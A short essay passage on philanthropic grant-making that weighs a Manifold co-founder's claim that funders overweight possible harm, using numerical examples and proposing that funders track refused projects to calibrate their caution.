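A co-founder of the prediction market Manifold thinks funders give too much weight to possible harm. In his first example, one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest do nothing. Funding all of them gives a total of +600, while a funder that picked only the ten safest-looking projects might well miss the valuable one. He admits that careful screening matters if two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, for a total of −1,000. But he believes that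 the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that many of the best look unpromising at first. Manifold itself looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for its first grant, and Y Combinator turned it down.

Nobody has the data to say which of his examples is closer to the truth. Technical research and training are probably more like the first, since most failures there only waste money. Political campaigns and investments in AI companies may be more like the second. Funders who took the same attitude to risk across the whole field would therefore be too strict with some grants and too lax with others.

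Some of the projects a funder refuses because of possible harm will find money elsewhere. If the funder recorded the harm it feared, it could check after two years whether that harm had occurred. If 20 such projects went ahead and none did any visible damage, the funder would have good reason to relax its checks on similar projects, though 20 cases couldn't rule out a rare disaster.
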